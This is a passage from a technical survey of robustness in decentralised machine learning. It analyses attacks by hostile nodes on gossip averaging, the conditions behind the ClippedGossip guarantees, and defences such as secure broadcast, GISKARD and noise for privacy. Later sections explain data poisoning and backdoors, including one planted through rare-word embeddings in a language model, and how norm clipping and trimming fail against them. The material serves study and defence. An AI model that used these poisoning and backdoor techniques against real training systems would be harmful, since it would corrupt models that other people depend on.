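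In the dumbbell, the sandtrap's victim was one end of the link between the groups, so isolating it also cut the groups off from each other. With the ideal threshold, the rest of the victim's group reached 35.8% and the other group 48.8%. The message that the hostile node sent the other nodes may also have contributed to their losses. Raynal and colleagues describe this message as an average of honest models, but the weights in their formula add up to less than one, so it would pull these nodes towards zero.

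The attacker in these tests was unrealistically well informed. It needs every model its target receives to calculate either message exactly, but in both networks it had no link to some of its targets' neighbours and so could not have seen their models.

### Did ClippedGossip's guarantee apply?

Raynal and colleagues state that their tests met all of ClippedGossip's assumptions, and conclude that the method does not protect nodes despite its proof of robustness. They describe the networks in enough detail to check whether the tests met those assumptions.

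In the torus, each link has a weight of 1/4, so the hostile weight δ is 0.25 at the hostile node's four neighbours. The honest subgraph has a spectral gap γ of 0.5 under the definition of He and colleagues. The consensus theorem requires

δ < γ²/32 ≈ 0.008,

and the hostile weight is 32 times this limit. If every link instead has a weight of 1, then b is 1 and μ₂ is 2. The later proof for ClippedGossip requires 8b < μ₂, which the torus misses by a factor of four. It even fails the general limit of 2b < μ₂, although only just, because the two sides are equal.

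The dumbbell is much further from the limit, since μ₂ is only about 0.35 and 2b is again 2. The weights also violate a basic assumption of ClippedGossip, that two honest neighbours give each other the same weight, because each node divides its weight equally among its neighbours. A node at the end of the central link has five neighbours and gives each 1/5, while the others in its group have three and give each 1/3.

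The tests therefore do not contradict the theorem, but they weaken the practical case for ClippedGossip. He and colleagues recommend it for sparse networks in general, largely because it did well against weaker attacks in tests that also lay far outside the conditions its guarantee covers.

With more links between honest nodes, the guarantee for CS+ would have applied. If all eight honest nodes were linked to each other, μ₂ would be 8, and one hostile neighbour per node would satisfy the condition 4b < μ₂.

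### Is federated learning always at least as robust?

Raynal and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their attacks, that decentralised learning can never be more robust than federated learning. They give four reasons:

- **Influence.** A participant contributes 1/n of a server's average but a much larger share of the average at a node with few neighbours. Only full connection reduces this share to 1/n, and the number of messages then grows with n² instead of n.
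- **Targeting.** An attack through a server affects everyone, whereas a hostile node can pick out the neighbour with the fewest honest links.
- **Inconsistent messages.** A hostile node can send each neighbour something different.
- **Information.** A hostile node sees individual models, while a participant in federated learning sees only the aggregate.

They tested the first reason by running dissensus against plain averaging in increasingly dense networks. The honest nodes' models differed most in a ring and least when all honest nodes were linked to each other.

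One experiment tested inconsistent messages in a fully connected network, where the hostile node returned each neighbour's own model with a little noise. Plain averaging did worse there than with a server, where the attacker could return only a noisy average. When the nodes used ClippedGossip or the geometric median, accuracy stayed above 75% and was almost the same as with a server.

Denser networks did not always help in the tests of DMPA. Under this attack, the trimmed mean's score on CIFAR-10 was 0.31 in the ring and 0.02 in the fully connected network. Feng and colleagues suggest that the longer paths in a ring slow the spread of the damage. Under ALIE, the trimmed mean did better in the fully connected network, where it scored 0.65, than in the ring, where it scored 0.26. Each honest node in a fully connected network receives more honest models, but it also receives models directly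 from every hostile node.

The broader conclusion holds if the server is honest. An honest server could receive all the models, simulate any decentralised network and its defence, and detect inconsistent messages, so removing it cannot add robustness against hostile participants. But the comparison omits the main reason for removing the server, which is that it may fail or be hostile. Federated learning then has no defence, while a decentralised network with enough honest links still has one.

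### Forcing a node to tell everyone the same thing

A secure broadcast protocol ensures that all honest nodes hold identical copies of every message. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) builds such a protocol into training. According to He and colleagues, the method also checks randomly chosen updates in each step, and more checks reduce the slowdown that attackers can cause.

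If all nodes combine the same messages by the same rule, they get the same result, so neither dissensus nor a sandtrap can separate them. Broadcasting messages does not protect against ALIE or reversed averages, which work even when every node receives the same message. Under plain averaging, a single message could still override every node.

As noted earlier, such protocols need links between all nodes, and He and colleagues reject digital signatures as a substitute in sparse networks.

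### Hiding individual models

The state-override attack depends on knowing the target's inputs. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, hide these inputs by replacing neighbour averaging with a median over the whole network. Randomly chosen committees of nodes calculate the median without seeing anyone's model. For each parameter, the method works as follows:

1. The committees announce a trial value.
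2. Each node compares its own value with the trial value and records a 1 if its own is no larger, and a 0 otherwise. It splits this answer into encrypted shares, which reveal nothing individually, and sends them to a committee.
3. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, replaces invalid answers with 0, and adds up the shares.
4. The totals pass up a tree of committees. The top committee adds noise and reveals only the noisy total.
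5. If the total is more than half the number of nodes, the median is probably no larger than the trial value. Otherwise it is probably larger. The committees halve the search range and repeat.

A hostile node can change each total by at most one, and every honest node receives the same result. The protocol tolerates hostile nodes if they make up less than a quarter of the network and the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts.

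Touat and colleagues estimate that in a network of 1,000 nodes, 10% of them hostile, the busiest node would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single parameter. With a million nodes, it would handle 1.99 terabytes. In some settings this is hundreds of times less data than if one committee did all the work. But the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even the earlier digit classifier with 7,840 weights would require about 3 petabytes per round in a network of 1,000.

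Hiding the models does not fix the median's weaknesses either. Touat and colleagues tested the aggregation rule without encryption on 100 nodes, 25 of them hostile, and let the attackers see all honest updates. When the nodes' data differed moderately, MNIST accuracy was 96% under reversed averages and 98% under ALIE. When about half the nodes each had at least three quarters of their images from one digit, accuracy under reversed averages fell to 18%. The trimmed mean reached 47% in the same test.

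### Adding noise to protect privacy

Nodes can hide their models with less overhead by adding random noise before sending them. In the method that Ye and colleagues analyse, each node clips the gradients of its individual training examples, takes its training step, adds Gaussian noise to the model and sends the result to its neighbours. This clipping limits how much the model can reveal about any one example, and a separate robust rule defends against hostile neighbours.

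Ye and colleagues prove that the noise increases the error that remains after defending against hostile nodes. It makes honest models differ more, so malicious values are harder to detect. In the ALIE example, the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.17. If each node adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is about 0.53, and an attacker using the same z can send a value three times as far from the mean.

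Large models make the problem worse for clipping. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 per parameter has a total length of about 1, the fixed threshold used in the MNIST tests of ClippedGossip. The nodes must either clip honest models more or raise the threshold, which gives hostile nodes more influence. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing a robust rule whose result stays close to a balanced average of the honest models, because the added noise affects such rules less.

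Giskard avoids much of this loss by adding noise only to the totals, after the nodes have compared their exact values. Touat and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal levels of privacy on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them hostile. Under reversed averages and the weakest privacy setting, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy. Adding noise to each node's update before aggregation gave 10% with the median and 16% with CAF, a more elaborate robust rule. Giskard had the best accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and privacy level.

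### Limiting fake identities

All these defences assume a limit on the number or weight of hostile nodes. An attacker who can create nodes freely can exceed any such limit. Suppose a node with four honest neighbours accepts every new link and gives all models equal weight, including its own. One hostile neighbour has a weight of 1/6, but five fake ones together have a weight of 1/2. Broadcast does not help, because every fake node can send everyone the same message. Giskard's limit of one quarter also applies to identities, so fake nodes can exceed it too.

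Only links to honest nodes help a node, so it can protect itself by being selective about its neighbours. Raynal and colleagues point out that many decentralised methods let participants choose their neighbours freely. An attacker can then connect to everyone and collect all the models needed for a state-override attack. Restricting new links makes this harder but also keeps out honest newcomers and may leave the honest subgraph too sparse.

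The alternative is to check identities. He et al. note that this is difficult without a central authority and sometimes requires complex systems such as blockchains or proof of personhood, which tries to ensure that each person can register only once. A central register would be simpler, but every node would again have to trust whoever runs it.

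## Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, hostile nodes follow the protocol and change only their training data, whereas in most of the attacks described so far they send whatever models they like. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* gives the example of social media users who help train a content filter and deliberately label harmful posts as safe.

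### Why poisoned models look ordinary

False labels do not produce unusually long gradients. In the linear digit classifier used earlier, the gradient for one image is the image multiplied by the difference between the list of ten predicted probabilities and a list with a 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the rest. The length of this difference is at most √2, whichever digit the label names. A node with many false labels may still stand out late in training, when honest nodes' gradients are short, but a node with a few false labels among many true ones may not.

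As the ALIE example showed, trimming and clipping both let through a hostile value that lies among the honest ones. An attacker using ALIE has to calculate such a value, but normal training on partly poisoned data can produce one without that step.

A backdoor may need only a few of a model's parameters. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attacker changes only the vectors that represent rare words in a language model. Even when the server's norm clipping was as strict as it could be without harming the main task, the backdoor ended up almost as effective as before. Clipping limits only the total length of a change, so a change of length 0.3 could alter each of a million parameters by 0.0003 or a single parameter by 0.3.

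### How small pulls add up

With own-model clipping, a node's hostile neighbours can shift its model by at most δτ per round, where δ is their total weight and τ is the clipping threshold. If δ is 0.1 and τ is 0.3, the limit is 0.03. The effect over many rounds depends on how strongly honest training pulls the model back.

Let e be the distance that the attacker has moved the model in one direction, and suppose the honest error grows as ½μe². The curvature μ measures how much the honest data resist this movement. A gradient step of size s multiplies e by 1 − sμ, and the hostile pull then adds δτ:

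e ← (1 − sμ) e + δτ

Starting from zero, the distance after t rounds is

e = (δτ / sμ) · (1 − (1 − sμ)ᵗ),

or simply δτt if μ is zero. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Curvature μ | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 19 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 3 | 30 | none |

The case in the first row reaches the balance of δτ/s calculated earlier. A backdoor is closer to the case in the last row. The honest nodes' images do not contain the trigger, so learning to respond to it barely changes a model's error on them, and training on them does little to undo the backdoor. If the hostile nodes train normally, the drift stops once the honest models have caught up with theirs, but by then the honest models contain the backdoor too.

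Halving a fixed threshold only doubles the number of rounds the attacker needs. A shrinking threshold can limit the attacker's total pull. If τ starts at 0.3 and falls by 1% every round, the hostile pulls add up to at most 0.1 · 0.3 / 0.01 = 3, however long training lasts. The shrinking threshold also limits how much the node can learn from its honest neighbours, because their pulls shrink too.

These figures assume that every honest node has the same hostile weight. If only two of 20 honest nodes have hostile neighbours and all 20 use the same threshold, the average honest model drifts by at most 0.003 per round instead of 0.03. The backdoor can still reach the other nodes. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that, under plain averaging, honest nodes without a hostile neighbour also learned the backdoor after several rounds, although in a ring it faded a few links from its source.

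### Norm clipping against backdoors at a server

The same arithmetic applies to the early server tests by Sun and colleagues. One of the thirty participants was an attacker, so δ was 1/30. The threshold of 3 let the attacker shift the average by up to 0.1 per round and stopped the backdoor, while the threshold of 5 allowed a shift of about 0.17 and did not stop it.

Honest training also resisted this backdoor more than it would resist an artificial trigger, because honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the 7s that the attacker wanted the model to misread. The attack became much weaker when fewer than 1% of participants were hostile. Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who plans over several rounds could do more damage under the same threshold.

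Norm clipping was less effective in later tests on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still had success rates of 60% to 70% with a clipping threshold of 10. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled as positive or negative, the success rate was still about 43% with a threshold of 15.

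### Backdoors among neighbours

Syros, Yar, Boboila, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea studied backdoors without a server in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits on three kinds of network, each with 60 nodes:

- **Random network.** Any two nodes had the same chance of a link, and a node had 5.5 neighbours on average.
- **Small-world network.** Nodes had 12 neighbours on average, and most of these were also linked to each other's neighbours through short paths.
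- **Scale-free network.** Nodes had 19 neighbours on average, but a few hubs had far more than the rest.

Three of the 60 nodes were hostile. They added a trigger to half of their training images, labelled those images as 2, and multiplied their updates by ten before sending them. The attack combined data poisoning with model poisoning. Within 200 rounds, the honest nodes' models classified at least 95% of normal images correctly on every network, but classified 99% of the images with the trigger as 2. The scale-free network was the most vulnerable, because the attacker had taken over its hubs.

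Syros and colleagues then tested defences on the small-world network with six hostile nodes. A trimmed mean that discarded one value at each end slowed learning and left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. This setting was probably too low, since six well-connected hostile nodes give the average honest node more than one hostile neighbour.

They also tested norm clipping, with each node clipping every update it used, including its own. An update is the change in a node's model during the round. With a threshold of 0.05, the models did not converge. A threshold of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success rate to 40% but also lowered accuracy considerably. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, accuracy fell less, but the backdoor succeeded almost as often as it did without a defence.

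They solved this by using two thresholds, 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the node's own. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%. The success rate also fell to zero within 100 rounds in a test with three hostile nodes and moderately different data, although accuracy rose more slowly.

The two thresholds let a node's own update be as large as ten neighbours' updates combined. This works well if a node can learn most of the task alone, and each node in the main tests had 5,200 images of digits to learn from. The hostile updates were also easy to counter by clipping, because they were ten times their normal size.

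Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10 photographs with one hostile node among 30. The node poisoned only 0.5% of its images, or about eight, and did not enlarge its updates. The backdoor still succeeded when the nodes had no defence. Clipping neighbours' updates contained it within 200 rounds, but lower clipping thresholds reduced accuracy more. The nodes could not clip during roughly the first 50 rounds, because their models first had to become similar enough for averaging to help. The study did not test an attacker who knows the clipping thresholds and adapts to them.

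### Later tests of trimming and clipping

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) retested the two-threshold defence in *Your Neighbors Know*, on networks of 16 nodes, two of them hostile. Each node had three neighbours, so one hostile neighbour had a quarter of the mixing weight. The hostile nodes trained on images with a small square in one corner and ignored the models they received, which kept the backdoor from fading.

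| Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, two thresholds | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very different data | 78.0% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately different data | 72.4% | 24.9% | 43.2% | 38.4% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 99.8% | 57.7% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 46.9% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 20.0% |

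The defence weakened the backdoor on every data set but never removed it, and accuracy was lower than with no defence. Biswas and colleagues also point out that nobody has given a rule for choosing the two thresholds.

Their own method, Argus, examines how a model behaves instead of how far it lies from others. Each node searches every model it receives for a small patch that would make the model choose the wrong class, then compares its result with those of the sender's other neighbours. Different nodes find similar patches when the trigger is real, but the patches do not match when they are false alarms caused by unusual data. Argus kept the backdoor's success rate below 7% in these tests, and accuracy stayed within five percentage points of what nodes achieved when given the identities of hostile neighbours. Argus searches only for small added patches, so it cannot find a backdoor that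 responds to a natural feature of an image.

Own-model clipping did poorly in a larger comparison. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences on networks of 20 nodes, each with ten neighbours. Three of the nodes were hostile; they poisoned a quarter of their data and used three attacks. Neurotoxin mainly changes parameters for which honest nodes have small gradients, while A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger itself. The table gives the backdoor's success rate at the worst-affected honest node, averaged over CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, each tested with similar and with different data across nodes.

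| Defence | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| Norm clipping | 29% | 43% | 79% |
| Own-model clipping | 70% | 58% | 77% |

Own-model clipping was the weakest of the 13 defences, with an average attack success rate of 68.5% across all the tests. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 67% of the time against every defence.

The tests did not meet the conditions of the ClippedGossip proofs. Each neighbour had a mixing weight of 5%, so even one hostile neighbour exceeded the limit of about 3% that the consensus theorem sets for a fully connected network. The nodes also started from different models, whereas He and colleagues assume a common one. Honest models may therefore begin far apart, and a threshold high enough to leave them unclipped also allows hostile models more influence.

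The backdoor's success also depended on the shape of the network. Bouchiha and colleagues ran Neurotoxin on six networks whose nodes learned to recognise human activities from smartphone sensors. Without a defence, the backdoor's peak success rate ranged from 65% on a network of 50 nodes with ten neighbours each to 98% on a ring. After the attack stopped, nodes using the trimmed mean lost the backdoor immediately on five networks. On the sixth, a small-world network, the backdoor lasted until the end of training, when its success rate was 44%.

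### When plain averaging beats robust rules

Peng, Li, Vlaski and Ling analyse a weaker attacker in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, published in January 2026. Hostile nodes have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol, and the attacker aims to make the model worse in general. Against this attacker, plain averaging with symmetric mixing weights has a smaller error than robust rules under some conditions.

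The proof rests on a simple calculation. Let p be the share of hostile nodes in the whole network. Symmetric averaging never changes the average of all the models, so only the gradient steps move it. The average gradient of all nodes is

(1 − p) · honest average + p · hostile average,

which differs from the honest average by p times the distance between the two. If no hostile node's gradient is further than A from the honest average, this difference is at most pA. After long training, the squared gradient of the honest error is therefore at most of the order p²A². The network's shape affects how quickly the nodes agree, but not this final error.

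The error of a robust rule depends instead on q, the largest share of hostile models that any honest node averages, counting its own model as one of the inputs. Let ξ be the largest distance between one honest node's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean and similar rules cannot guarantee an error below the order of q² times the smaller of A² and ξ². This lower limit applies to rules that return the honest value whenever all honest inputs agree and form a majority. It does not apply to ClippedGossip, whose proved error in a well-connected network is at most of the order of qξ².

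When nodes hold very different data, A and ξ are of similar size, because a node with false labels differs from the average about as much as an honest node with rare data. The comparison then comes down to p² against q², and plain averaging has the smaller error if p is smaller than q. It can also do better in two other cases:

- **The honest subgraph is disconnected.** A hostile node that follows the protocol still passes on what it learned from honest nodes on one side to those on the other. A robust rule may discard this information.
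- **The honest subgraph is sparse and q is high.** The guarantees for robust rules require good connections and a small enough q, while the bound for plain averaging does not.

Peng and colleagues tested all three cases with ten nodes, one of them hostile. On MNIST, the hostile node replaced each label b with 9 − b, so a 3 became a 6. They also trained a larger model on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the tests where data differed most between nodes, each node held a single digit or ten classes of photographs that no other node had.

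In a densely linked network, p was 1/10 and q was 1/9, so the two error orders differed by a factor of only 1.2. Two filtering rules, one of them iterative outlier scissor, did best when the data differed moderately, and plain averaging was among the best methods when the data differed strongly. In a line network where the hostile node separated the honest nodes, the trimmed mean lost much of its accuracy on the most varied data, and plain averaging did best.

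The third network was a fan, with nine honest nodes in a line and the hostile node linked to all of them. Its q was 1/3, which makes q² about 11 times p². Plain averaging was again the most accurate method on the most varied data, but some robust rules beat it when the data was similar. Trimming is also very difficult on a fan, because the nodes at the ends of the line have only two neighbours, one of them hostile.

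Further tests on TinyImageNet used the most varied data and densely linked networks. Either up to three of ten nodes were hostile, or one node was hostile in a network of up to 30. Plain averaging was always among the three most accurate methods.

### Why this does not contradict the earlier results

Earlier examples showed that one hostile node can make a plain average equal any vector. That node can send any model, so A and the bound p²A² can be arbitrarily large. False labels cannot have this effect in the linear classifier, because the gradients they produce are limited in length.

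The hostile node must also keep averaging. In the three-node line described earlier, C drew A and B to 9 by sending its starting value in every round. If C follows the protocol, all three converge to 4, even if C's value comes from false data. C's first message is the same in both cases, but C can gain complete control only by refusing to average.

The bound also provides little assurance against backdoors, because it limits only the error on honest data. A model can fit those data perfectly and still misclassify every image that carries a trigger.
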